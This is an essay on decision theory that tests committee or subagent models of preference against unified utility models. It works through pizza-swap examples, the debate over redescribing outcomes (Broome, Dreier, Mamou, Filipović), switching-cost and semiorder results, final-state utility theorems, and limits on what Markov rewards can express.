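Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's model of loss aversion predicts this behavior in some cases. In the model, people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Masatlioglu and Ok take a version in which gaining a mug is worth 1, losing one is worth −2, and gaining m dollars is worth m<sup>0.8</sup>. A person with nothing chooses between a mug plus $100 and $103 alone. The mug and $100 are worth 1 + 39.81 = 40.81, and $103 is worth 40.76, so she takes the mug and $100. If someone then offers her $103 in exchange for both, she loses 2 by giving up the mug and gains 3<sup>0.8</sup> = 2.41 from the extra three dollars, so she swaps. A single function of outcomes and reference points thus predicts behavior that the committee model rules out, and an experiment could test which is right.

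Masatlioglu and Ok also have a weaker model, in which a person has one utility function and, for each status quo, a set of options she is willing to consider. It can reproduce the pizza committee's choices by excluding whatever David or John would veto, and it still rules out circles. But it allows her to refuse a shortcut, because she might be willing to consider pepperoni when she holds mushroom but not when she holds cheese. So refused shortcuts would be evidence for this single-utility model over the committee, and repeated failures to find any would be some evidence for the committee.

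In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) objects to the usual practice of letting a person's preferences change with what she owns. This treats her as a different agent for each endowment, which makes many properties of her preferences impossible to test and leaves no way to judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. Mandler proposes instead that her preferences are unchanging but incomplete. If so, she shouldn't pay a dollar to swap a mug for chocolate and also, when she starts with the chocolate, pay a dollar to swap it for the mug. Preferences that change with ownership could explain both payments.

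Wentworth's essay dealt only with outcomes that are certain and left uncertainty as an open problem. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already solved part of this problem in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004). They dropped the assumption that a person ranks every pair of gambles and kept the other standard assumptions about choice between gambles. They proved that, for any such person, there is a set of utility functions for which the person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set.

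If a committee of this kind swaps mushroom for pepperoni, it must also swap an even chance of mushroom or cheese for an even chance of pepperoni or cheese, because each member expects to gain half as much from the second swap as from the first. If an agent makes the first swap but refuses the second, no committee of expected utility maximizers fits its choices, however many members the committee has.

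Gambles also show how far the members disagree. If the utilities in David and John's table apply to gambles, David values anchovy at three quarters of the way from cheese to sausage, and John at one quarter. The committee will then trade anchovy for a gamble between sausage and cheese only if the chance of sausage is at least 75 percent, and trade the gamble for anchovy only if that chance is at most 25 percent. If the chance is between 25 and 75 percent, the committee keeps whichever option it already has.

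Members could also disagree about facts instead of tastes. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, derives a rule for a person with one utility function and several sets of probabilities, who leaves the status quo only for something better according to all of them. Suppose she has a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and she thinks the chance of rain could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. She will refuse to swap it for a ticket that pays $10 if it stays dry, even with a dollar added, because at a 60 percent chance of rain her ticket is worth $6 and the offer only $5. If she had started with the dry ticket, she would have refused the reverse swap. She passes the sweetening test, but the members of her committee all have the same tastes. Ortoleva's axioms include a version of the mixing condition, so the coin-toss test can refute this model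 as well.

### Looking for subagents inside the system

A defender of subagents can say that the model was always about a system's internal structure, for which behavior is only indirect evidence. Wentworth distinguishes claims about structure from claims about behavior, and offers an evolutionary argument for connecting them. If an organism already consists of subagents with vetoes, a mutation that alters what one of them wants produces another committee, which still doesn't waste resources by going in circles. If the organism has some other architecture that happens to behave like a committee, almost any mutation will end the resemblance and make it start wasting resources. Evolution can therefore modify committees much more easily than imitations of them, and Wentworth conjectures that subagent-like behavior generally won't evolve without a subagent-like architecture.

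This gives some reason to expect explicit goals inside evolved systems, but no reason to expect several instead of one. A mutation that alters a single utility function also produces a system that never goes in circles. To conclude that evolved systems contain subagents, Wentworth also needs his claim that selection doesn't penalize path dependence much, and Soares's point that committees pass up gains counts against that claim.

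The argument also assumes that mutations change the subagents' preferences but not their vetoes. If a mutation replaced the vetoes with majority voting, three subagents could return to an option they had traded away. If one ranked A over B over C, another B over C over A, and the third C over A over B, two of the three would approve each swap of B for A, A for C, and C for B.

In a market, the internal claim is easy to check. The traders have separate accounts, so an observer can see whether any of them accepts a deal that leaves him worse off. She can also see what the market does after a trader leaves. Brains and artificial neural networks don't come with labeled members. Wentworth has suggested looking in trained networks and bacteria, though he thinks we first need better theory to know what to look for.

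Finding several separate signals of value would not show that a system is a committee, because a single optimizer might also compute the taste, price and healthiness of a pizza in different places and then add them up. For that optimizer, a big enough improvement in taste makes up for a worse price, but in a committee the subagent that cares about price would still veto the swap. So a researcher who could raise one signal artificially should check whether the system ever accepts a loss on another.

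A more direct test would be to disable the parts one at a time. If David and John were parts of a network, disabling John would leave David's ranking, and the network would start swapping mushroom or pepperoni for anchovy. Disabling David would leave John's ranking, and the network would start swapping anchovy for mushroom or pepperoni. In a unified system with a penalty for changing toppings, removing the penalty would also end the refusals, but the system would then follow the same ranking every time, with anchovy between mushroom and pepperoni. If disabling each of two parts made a network accept opposite trades that it had previously refused, that would be good evidence for subagents.

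## When two histories count as different outcomes

Both models need a fixed list of outcomes, so someone has to decide which differences make two outcomes distinct. Philosophers came to this question through transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Some people seem to violate it for good reasons, and splitting one outcome into two can make their preferences transitive again. Philosophers call this reindividuation, and they have mostly asked when a reasonable person may do it, which is a different question from whether a model still forbids any choices afterwards.

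### Maurice and the emptiness problem

In John Broome's standard example, Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But if he has to choose between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly not to. His preferences are cyclical, although he has a sensible reason for each.

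Maurice's preferences are not circular if staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering count as different outcomes. He prefers the first to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the second.

Redescribing outcomes in this way can make anyone's preferences transitive. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain stocks when he sees them next to certain others. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, he can rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences become transitive. If any difference is enough to make two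 outcomes distinct, no preferences can violate transitivity, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses the problem against a view he associates with David Hume. On this view, no preference is irrational on its own, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as circular ones. But if people can split outcomes as they like, no combination of choices is circular. To prevent this, the moderate Humean has to say that some differences aren't worth caring about, which implies that certain preferences are irrational on their own and so contradicts her view.

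### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's principle is that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, people could distinguish outcomes however they liked, but would have to be indifferent between any two that didn't differ in a justifier. Herb is irrational under either version, assuming his feelings about neighboring stocks are no justifier. He then has to rank "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" equally, so they can't be at opposite ends of his ranking.

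Maurice's case is less clear, and two philosophers who apply Broome's principle to this example, which is Broome's own, reach different conclusions. A justifier has to affect how good the outcome is, and on Filipović's reading Maurice has one if staying at home really would be cowardly. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the principle to imply that the two ways of staying at home are the same outcome. We can't use the principle to settle the case until we decide whether cowardice makes a day at home worse.

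Filipović makes the problem harder by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose Maurice knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down the real ones. Feeling silly is unpleasant and depends on the rejected alternative, but the same is true of Herb's hatred of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. If feeling silly is a justifier and Herb's hatred isn't, Broome needs a list of the feelings that people may rationally have. If feeling silly isn't a justifier, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that bothers him.

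Filipović suspects that Broome would reject the silliness as a reason to distinguish the outcomes, because Broome elsewhere refuses to split an outcome in two on the grounds that a comparison can bring new considerations to mind without changing how good the outcome is. Borderline cases like this don't undermine the principle, since it still gives a clear answer in Herb's case. But applying it requires a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse, which requirements of consistency can't provide.

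### Letting the agent decide

In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by looking at the agent's other preferences. Maurice's new ranking implies that he prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because if mountaineering is available, he turns it down by staying at home. Dreier thinks Maurice can still imagine staying at home without the cowardice and ask whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he hasn't noticed that his preferences are circular, or doesn't care what he turns down, they are irrational.

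Wentworth denied that his traveler could rank two routes to New York, but the traveler could easily tell us which trip he would rather have had. Standard decision theory also provides a precedent for such preferences. Filipović points out that Leonard Savage's version relies on preferences between acts that each lead to a single outcome whatever happens in the world, and people rarely get to choose such acts.

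A bigger problem is that Herb passes Dreier's test. He can say that he likes Fiat-instead-of-Renault better than Volkswagen, and better than Fiat-instead-of-Volkswagen. These answers are natural for someone with his feelings, but as Filipović says, they don't make his actual choices any less circular.

Mamou objects that people with good reasons can also fail the test. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to Rome because she would be homesick in Rome, knowing that she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. So she fails the test that Maurice passes.

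Dreier could reply that the test should use the outcome that Mauricette herself would split, which is Rome. From best to worst, her ranking would then be (1) Rome instead of mountaineering, (2) mountaineering, (3) home, and (4) Rome instead of home. Mamou answers that Mauricette would have to check every imaginary comparison of this kind before she could claim to be rational. That doesn't seem like much to ask for three holidays, and Herb is the more serious difficulty.

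Mamou's own proposal is that no redescription should be needed. Decision theory applies only after someone has described the problem, and that description should include everything the agent cares about. For example, when a textbook offers bets on the color of a ball and lists only the payoffs, the reader can assume that the gambler doesn't care about the color for its own sake. Maurice can say that he cares only about where he goes, in which case he is irrational, or that he also minds looking like a coward, in which case he isn't, but he can't claim that both descriptions are complete.

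We need a separate theory of representation to determine which description is complete, and Mamou thinks philosophers still have to develop one. He wants to keep it apart from the theory of decision because if a single theory covered both descriptions and decisions, we couldn't tell which of them had gone wrong. His example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will die. The two choices have the same numbers, so people look inconsistent, but only if we assume they care about nothing except how many live and die.

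Decision theory can sometimes show that a description of an outcome includes too much, but it can't show that the description leaves out something the gambler cares about. For example, if the room will be equally warm whichever bet the gambler takes, its temperature can't affect the decision and can be left out.

Mamou considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem, since it gives an option the same value however one divides it up. In that theory, the value of staying at home is an average over whether it is cowardly:

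V(home) = V(home, not cowardly) × P(not cowardly | home) + V(home, cowardly) × P(cowardly | home).

Suppose that staying at home without cowardice is worth 4, Rome 3, mountaineering 2, and staying at home with cowardice 1. If p is the probability that staying at home would be cowardly, staying at home is worth 4 − 3p. When the alternative is Rome, p is 0 and home is worth 4, so Maurice stays. When the alternative is mountaineering, p is 1 and home is worth 1, so he goes. He would choose home over mountaineering only if p were less than two thirds. The formula reproduces his circle with the four values fixed, but it doesn't show whether he should care about cowardice. Mamou concludes that we can learn no more from Jeffrey's theory than from Savage's about whether Maurice is rational.

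Filipović replies to Mamou with the example of Herb, who cares a lot about which stocks are next to each other. If Herb's interests determine both what counts as an outcome and how he ranks outcomes, he will hardly ever be inconsistent, because whatever made him rank Fiat in two different places is also a reason to count it as two outcomes. Banning descriptions that mention only the alternatives wouldn't help. Herb could still split Fiat on the grounds that Italian cars will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War.

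### Leaving out the rejected alternative

Filipović thinks we should give up fine descriptions altogether. He would count something as an outcome only if a person can choose it, exchange it, and end up with it regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then a single outcome, and Maurice's feelings about what he turned down are reasons for his choice, not part of what he chooses. Outcomes can still differ in their history. Filipović accepts Dreier's example in which $100 stolen and $100 received as a gift are different outcomes, because the difference doesn't depend on the other options.

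This approach has the advantage of using the same outcomes as a money pump. Even if we accept Maurice's finer description and agree that it makes his preferences transitive, a dealer can charge him for each swap round his circle, as with the stamp collector. Broome thought this was unfair because staying at home becomes cowardly as soon as the dealer offers mountaineering, so the dealer has taken away something Maurice had paid for, like a thief who steals a man's shirt and sells it back to him. Filipović answers that the dealer knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and only offers him trades he wants.

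The disadvantage is that Maurice now violates transitivity. Filipović accepts this and concludes that transitivity isn't a requirement in every domain. Where different considerations matter in different comparisons, people might do better with another rule, such as Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which a person takes the first acceptable option. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes the first one offered and stops, so his circular preferences never cost him money. Filipović also cites a review by Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms of rationality. The review found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them.

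But unless someone specifies the domains in advance, the emptiness problem comes back. Whenever a person's choices form a cycle, a defender of transitivity could say that the requirement didn't apply. Filipović acknowledges that matching rules to environments is far from complete.

Wentworth's criterion is similar, though he was trying to describe systems rather than judge them. A commenter on his 2019 essay suggested that preferences only look incomplete because the model leaves out some of the conditions they depend on. Wentworth replied that in a market those conditions are internal to the system. The commenter answered that the boundary between internal and external was somewhat arbitrary, because it depended on what we can observe, and that a better model would include both.

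Wentworth answered that the boundary depends on what the system can choose or trade, not on what we can observe. Internal variables are the parts of the system that produce the choice. People can observe much of a market's distribution of wealth, but the market can't choose it. A market can't choose the radius of the moon either, though it could trade in the radius if someone found a way to change it. But if a market chose its own distribution of wealth, the market mechanism would break down.

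This is a good answer to the objection that the boundary only reflects what we can see. It is less convincing for people, who often make choices about their own inner workings. A smoker who asks a friend to hide her cigarettes is choosing what her later self will be able to do, and perhaps what she will want. The boundary can move even in a market. If an outside buyer insisted on buying from one particular trader, the offer would include part of the distribution of wealth. So the criterion depends on which offers we allow.

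### A kept pizza and a rich trader

These criteria can disagree about the two cases that matter most here. One is whether a mushroom pizza the eater kept is a different outcome from one it got by a swap. The other is whether a market with a given number of shares is a different outcome when its two traders are equally rich than when one has five sixths of the wealth.

| Criterion | Mushroom kept or got by a swap | Wealth equal or concentrated |
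| --- | --- | --- |
| A difference that justifies a preference | Same, unless the swap itself makes things worse | Different |
| The agent's other preferences | Different if the eater would prefer one | Unclear, because nobody can ask a market |
| Everything the agent cares about | Different if the eater cares | Unclear, because the traders care but the market may not |
| What one can end up with whatever the alternatives | Unclear | Same, if the market's total holdings are the commodity |
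| What someone could offer in a trade | Different | Same, unless offers can name the seller |

Broome's criterion and Wentworth's disagree about both cases, in opposite directions. A person might have a good reason to prefer her own wedding ring to an identical one, but it is hard to think of a similar reason for a pizza, so Broome would probably say that the two mushroom pizzas are the same outcome. Under Wentworth's criterion they can be different, because someone could offer the eater another mushroom pizza in exchange for its own, giving it a choice between keeping and swapping. Who is rich clearly can affect how good an outcome is, so Broome's criterion can count a difference in wealth as a difference in outcome, but Wentworth treats wealth as part of the machinery.

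Filipović's criterion has trouble with the pizza because "kept" describes both how the eater obtained it and what the eater turned down. He allows outcomes to differ in how something was obtained, such as whether money was stolen or given, but not in which alternatives were rejected.

The criteria that refer to the agent's concerns give different results for systems that make exactly the same choices. If asked, David and John would say they didn't mind how they had obtained their mushroom pizza. They refuse anchovy because John likes it less. A single eater who disliked change could make the same refusals, but would say that he did mind. So for Dreier and Mamou, the redescription is right for the single eater and wrong for David and John, although it fits the choices of both.

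The market example raises the question of whether the two models are being compared fairly. Suppose the only outcomes are the total numbers of shares the market holds, and someone offers it two Google shares for three Apple shares. In the earlier example, a Google share is worth two Apple shares when the first trader has five sixths of the wealth, so the market accepts. When the traders are equally rich, the shares trade one for one, so it refuses. Neither a utility function over total holdings nor a committee whose members have fixed utilities over total holdings can explain both responses. The committee can't because every member would have to approve the swap in the first case, and at least one would have to veto the same swap in the second.

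The traders fit the committee model only because each of them cares about his own shares, so the list of outcomes has to say who owns what. The unified model should be allowed to use the same list. Even then, the unified model fails if the offers include transfers between traders. The market won't move $100 from the first trader to the second, because the first would veto it, and it won't make the reverse transfer either. It would still refuse both transfers if each trader also got an extra dollar, since one of them would be $99 worse off. But it would accept the extra dollars on their own. A single utility function over who owns what can't produce all these choices. This is a legitimate advantage of the committee model, but it depends on counting the distribution of wealth as something people can offer the market, which Wentworth's criterion was meant to exclude.

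### Reasonable preferences and refutable models

Roberto Fumagalli, in a 2020 article that Filipović discusses, considers several complaints about redescription, including that it makes decision theory trivial and that it makes the theory unfalsifiable. Filipović thinks Fumagalli's answers about what people ought to do are close to Broome's and Mamou's. Redescription risks making transitivity trivial as a standard for judging people, because nobody could fall short of it. When transitivity is instead part of a model for predicting people, the worry is unfalsifiability, since no choice could contradict it.

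A criterion can address the first danger without addressing the second. Suppose someone refuses to swap pizzas after sunset because he thinks it brings bad luck. Broome would not count "swapped after sunset" as a separate outcome, because the preference isn't reasonable. But a model that included it would predict his choices well, and would be easy to test, since it implies that he will swap in the morning. The argument about subagents concerns what produces a system's choices, so it doesn't matter there whether the choices are reasonable.

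A model is refutable only if someone fixes the list of outcomes before seeing the choices. Broome's criterion can provide this list if he writes down the justifiers in advance. But if a person's choices then contradict the model, she may just care about something that Broome thinks she shouldn't, and a single utility function might still describe her choices.

Dreier's and Mamou's criteria become useful if the agent states beforehand what it cares about. If an eater says she cares only about toppings, and then refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy or the reverse, even with a bonus, her defender can't afterwards explain the refusals by a dislike of change. If she says she dislikes change, we can ask her to rank kept mushroom, kept anchovy, and each topping obtained by a swap, and check her later choices against that ranking. This won't work for a market or a bacterium, and people may be wrong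 about their own reasons.

Filipović's and Wentworth's criteria don't require testimony. An outsider can list the outcomes by looking at what is on offer, which makes these criteria more useful for testing models of behavior.

Even Wentworth's more generous verdict on the pizza leaves something for the unified model to get wrong. Suppose the list records the topping, any bonus, and whether the eater kept the pizza or got it by a swap, and nothing else. David and John's committee responds to four offers, each with a small bonus, as follows:

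- Holding mushroom, it accepts mushroom plus the bonus.
- Holding anchovy, it accepts anchovy plus the bonus.
- Holding mushroom, it refuses anchovy plus the bonus.
- Holding anchovy, it refuses mushroom plus the bonus.

To fit these choices, a utility function would have to rank mushroom plus the bonus, got by a swap, above kept mushroom, and kept mushroom at least as high as anchovy plus the bonus. It would also have to rank anchovy plus the bonus above kept anchovy, and kept anchovy at least as high as mushroom plus the bonus. Mushroom plus the bonus would then rank above itself, so no utility function over this list fits all four choices. Simply distinguishing kept pizzas from swapped ones therefore doesn't rationalize the committee's choices.

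Hobson's version escapes because it also records whether the topping changed, which Wentworth's criterion allows. The criterion also allows whole evenings to count as outcomes. Someone who starts with mushroom can keep it or swap it for anchovy and then swap back, so she can choose between two histories that end with the same pizza. Likewise, the criterion allows every history the system could still bring about. A defender of the unified model could use those histories to fit whatever the system does from then on, unless the model also limits how the utility function can depend on them.

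## Limits on histories that make the unified model refutable

If a utility function can depend on whole histories in any way, the unified model rules out no pattern of choice. Economists and AI researchers have studied several ways of limiting that dependence. Each rules out some pattern of choice, but some still allow everything David and John do. The calculations below about pizzas and other dishes are new, and the general theorems are due to the people named with them.

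### Only the final state counts

The strictest limit lets utility depend only on the final state. Wentworth and Lorell proved a theorem about this case in 2024, for a system that moves from state to state in steps until a final time. At each step the system sees the current state and picks an action, and the two together determine the next state. Each final state has a value, and the system gets no reward along the way.

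Their example is a system that can get from any state to any other at every step, but always stays where it is. Suppose an eater can exchange its pizza for mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni every ten minutes, and eats whatever it has at nine o'clock. If it starts with mushroom, it ends with mushroom, although it could have ended with either of the others. So if it is doing the best it can, mushroom is worth at least as much to it as anchovy or pepperoni. The same reasoning applies when it starts with anchovy or pepperoni, so all three must be worth the same.

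The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at an earlier time is the value of the best final state the system can still reach from it. Suppose A and B are both available from two different states, and the system goes to A from one and to B from the other. For both choices to be optimal, A and B must have the same value at that time, and so must the final states the system goes on to reach from them. If chains of these equalities connect every final state, the system's behavior is optimal only if all final states are equally valuable, in which case any other behavior would be optimal too. If they don't, one can group the connected final states, order the groups as the system's choices imply, and use each group's position as its value. The behaviors that no interesting utility function over final states can explain are therefore exactly those whose chains connect every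 final state.

A final-state utility function can explain David and John's behavior at this pizza counter. If they start with mushroom, they exchange it for pepperoni, and otherwise they keep what they have. The function must give anchovy and pepperoni the same value, but it can give mushroom a lower one. To refute such a function, an experimenter has to make the last offer a single pizza with a small bonus. David and John refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy plus the bonus, and they also refuse to trade anchovy for mushroom plus the bonus, so mushroom would have to be better than anchovy and anchovy better than mushroom.

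The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that there is no reward along the way. Without that assumption, one could make every behavior optimal again by rewarding the system at each step for whatever it does, by enough to outweigh future rewards. The theorem also assumes that the system has no memory outside the state, although it can take account of the time, and that it knows which state it is in. If it were uncertain about its state, it would no longer make sense to give each earlier state a value. The theorem doesn't need perfect optimization, though. If the eater who always stays put is never more than ten cents short of the best they could do, the values of the three toppings differ by at most ten cents.

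Wentworth and Lorell also refine an earlier comparison with electric fields. One can produce any electric field by putting charges in the right places, but a field in empty space must satisfy much tighter constraints. Similarly, a utility function that rewards each step as it happens can fit any behavior, but one that depends only on the distant future can't. They conclude that a system that is good at steering distant things must behave like a maximizer in a substantial sense.

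A commenter pointed out that if the system always starts in the same place, and no two routes lead to the same final state, then whatever it does is the best way of getting to where it ends up. Wentworth agreed that this was technically correct. For example, if the pizza counter prints a receipt listing every exchange, and the receipt is part of the final state, one can always say the eater wanted that receipt.

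The same commenter noted that the laws of physics preserve information, so a preference never to use one's little finger is technically a preference about the positions and speeds of air molecules in 2050. He considered this an irrelevant technicality, and Wentworth replied that no real agent can observe the world in that much detail. But two routes can lead to the same final state only if the description of that state leaves out some details, so someone still has to decide whether to include the receipt.

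### A fixed cost for every trade

Trading usually takes some time or trouble, so it is reasonable to let the system lose a fixed amount of utility, c, each time it trades. History then matters only through the number of trades. Let u be the value of a topping, and let s be the value of a bonus that is worth the same with either topping. If an indifferent system keeps what it has, three choices are enough to refute this model:

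- Holding mushroom, the system accepts mushroom plus the bonus. This requires s > c.
- Holding mushroom, it refuses anchovy plus the bonus. This requires u(anchovy) + s − u(mushroom) ≤ c.
- Holding anchovy, it refuses mushroom plus the bonus. This requires u(mushroom) + s − u(anchovy) ≤ c.

Adding the two refusals cancels the toppings and leaves 2s ≤ 2c, so s is at most c. But the acceptance requires s to be more than c. David and John make all three choices when the bonus is worth half a unit to each of them, so no fixed cost per trade can explain their behavior, whatever values the toppings have. The same argument rules out a swapping threshold, which leads to the same choices as a fixed cost.

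The assumption that the bonus is worth the same with either topping is safe if the bonus is a dollar, but it might fail if the bonus is extra cheese, which could go better with mushroom than with anchovy. A fourth offer makes the assumption unnecessary. If the system also accepts anchovy plus the bonus when it holds anchovy, the bonus is worth more than c with each topping, so its values with the two toppings add up to more than 2c. This contradicts the two refusals, which require the sum to be at most 2c.

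### A cost for changing the topping

The test fails if only a change of topping has a cost, as Hobson suggested in his comment on *Why Subagents?*. With a cost of 0.6, his version already reproduced David and John's swaps on a single scale, but a bonus worth more than 0.1 would have made it swap mushroom for anchovy. The following values, with a cost of 1.5, leave more room for a bonus:

| Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
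| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Every swap that David and John accept gains at least 2 on this scale, and every swap they refuse gains at most 1, so the system still matches their choices for all ten pairs. Even with a bonus of 0.4, anchovy is only 1.4 better than mushroom, which isn't enough to outweigh the penalty for swapping.

The full table of which pizza swaps the system accepts is no evidence for subagents over a single eater who dislikes change. Measuring how big a bonus it takes to overcome each refusal could still distinguish the two.

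A different menu can do better. Suppose David and John have these utilities for four dishes:

| Utility to | Soup | Stew | Salad | Pie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

They will swap soup for stew and salad for pie, because both of them gain. One of them vetoes every other swap. If a single eater with a fixed cost c for changing dishes made the same choices, the two swaps it accepts would require

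[u(stew) − u(soup)] + [u(pie) − u(salad)] > 2c.

It would also refuse to swap soup for pie or salad for stew, and those two refusals would require

[u(pie) − u(soup)] + [u(stew) − u(salad)] ≤ 2c.

The left-hand sides are the same four numbers in a different order, so the two statements can't both be true. This test doesn't need a bonus, and the experimenter doesn't have to know c.

In 1956, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce studied choosers of this type, who prefer one option to another only if it is better by more than some fixed amount. He called their preferences semiorders. According to a theorem usually credited to Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes, preferences over a finite list are a semiorder if and only if they contain neither of two patterns. One is the four-dish pattern, in which the system ranks the options within each of two pairs but ranks nothing in one pair against anything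 in the other.

The other forbidden pattern is a chain of three options, each better than the last, with a fourth option that the system won't swap for any of them in either direction. A fixed cost c can't produce this pattern. Each of the two steps up the chain gains more than c, so together they gain more than 2c. But the system refuses to go from the bottom of the chain to the fourth option, or from there to the top. Each refusal means a gain of at most c, so the whole climb can gain at most 2c.

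The pizza table contains neither pattern. The only unranked pairs are anchovy with mushroom and anchovy with pepperoni. Anchovy still ranks above cheese and below sausage.

With three options, a fixed cost for changing can reproduce the choices of every possible committee, but this share falls as the menu grows. With four options, it can reproduce 183 of the 219 possible patterns of committee preferences, with five, 2,371 of 4,231, and with ten, only about one in 470. Choices from a long menu that fit a committee therefore have a good chance of ruling out a fixed cost, unless something about the system makes semiorders likely.

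A committee of at most three members can reproduce any semiorder over a finite set of options. So any record of accepted and refused swaps that refutes the committee model also refutes the fixed-cost model, while some records refute only the fixed-cost model. When choices fit both models, as the pizza choices do, this is some reason to prefer the fixed-cost model, because more possible choices could have refuted it.

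A defender of the unified model might let the difficulty of switching vary, since the eater may find some dishes particularly hard to give up and others particularly hard to start on. We can then give each dish a lower number, its value minus the difficulty of starting on it, and an upper number, its value plus the difficulty of giving it up. The eater swaps only if the new dish's lower number exceeds the old dish's upper number. Such preferences, called interval orders, allow the chain of three with an unrelated fourth option, because the fourth dish might be hard both to start on and to give up.

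But they don't allow the choices among the four dishes. Stew's lower number is above soup's upper number, because the eater swaps soup for stew. Soup's upper number is at least as high as pie's lower number, because the eater refuses to swap soup for pie. Likewise, pie's lower number is above salad's upper number, which is at least as high as stew's lower number. So stew's lower number would have to be above itself.

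To fit the four dishes, the cost has to depend on the combination of old and new dish. *Costly switching from a status quo* (Guney and Richter, 2018) gives axioms for such a theory, in which a person picks the option with the highest utility minus the cost of switching to it. Going from soup to pie could then have a high cost even if soup is easy to leave and pie is easy to start on. If no cost is negative, every swap the person accepts must increase her utility, so her swaps can't form a cycle, but she can refuse any swap. With three toppings, this model allows 25 of the 27 patterns, compared with 19 for committees.

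The model becomes more restrictive when the same cost applies to several decisions. Guney and Richter use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected. A switching cost can explain why someone who starts out cooperating doesn't defect. They find that the model still rules out some patterns of behavior across different versions of the game. Suppose she cooperates when defecting would gain her five dollars. If her switching cost stays the same, she shouldn't defect in another version where it would gain her only three.

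### Remembering the last few steps

To include a penalty for changing the topping, the utility function needs to depend on only one earlier topping. More generally, it could depend on the last K toppings for some fixed K. To refute such a model, an experimenter would need two histories that share the last K toppings but lead to different choices from the same offers, with a small bonus to rule out indifference.

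The eater who always wants a topping it hasn't tried is an example. After anchovy, pepperoni and mushroom, in that order, it chooses cheese over anchovy. If it had started with cheese instead of anchovy, it would choose anchovy. The last two toppings are the same in both cases, so a memory of only those two can't explain its choices. The same test could show that a market's choices depend on wealth that its traders gained many trades ago.

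But no limit on memory can rule out David and John, because their choices depend only on what they hold and what someone offers them. One can subtract a point whenever the system departs from their rule, and recognizing a departure doesn't require remembering anything else. Likewise, the stamp collector who pays to go round in a circle needs to know only which stamp she has. With limited memory, the unified model can't explain choices by events in the distant past, but it can still explain a veto or a money pump.

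AI researchers have studied a similar limit on the rewards they use to train systems. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues ask in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent with such rewards. They let the designer specify a task as a set of acceptable rules of behavior, a partial ranking of rules, or a partial ranking of trajectories, and they prove that each type includes tasks no Markov reward can capture.

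One example is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A version with pizzas shows why this is hard to capture with rewards. Suppose an eater likes having mushroom on two evenings as much as having anchovy on both, and prefers either plan to having one of each. If each evening's reward depends only on that evening's topping, the two matching plans must have the same combined reward as the two mixed plans, because each pair includes each topping once on each evening. So the matching plans can't both be better than the mixed ones. They can be if the state also records the previous evening's topping, because the second evening's reward can then depend on whether the topping changed.

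*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives an exact condition for sets of optimal rules. Each state must have a list of best actions, and the optimal rules must be exactly the rules that always choose from those lists. If two rules are optimal, any mixture of them must then be optimal too. For example, if going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then so is going north in some places and east in others.

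A single deterministic rule always meets this condition, since each state's list can contain just the action that the rule picks. So the tasks that Markov rewards can't express don't help an observer who has only seen one system follow one rule, but they do help if she knows that the system finds several rules equally good. For example, an eater might have mushroom all week in some weeks and anchovy all week in others, and turn down a dollar to mix them within a week. A reward that depends only on each evening's topping couldn't explain this.

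The restriction extends beyond contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable rules for each of a range of small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, Markov rewards couldn't express some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable rules differed more from one another. The researchers also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward, or shows that none exists, in polynomial time.

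Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward expressing it in all of them. This suggests a stronger test of the unified model, which is to ask whether one reward fits the system's behavior in all the environments. A researcher shouldn't let a defender of the model fit a new reward each time the available moves change. Abel and colleagues show that their procedure extends to this test.

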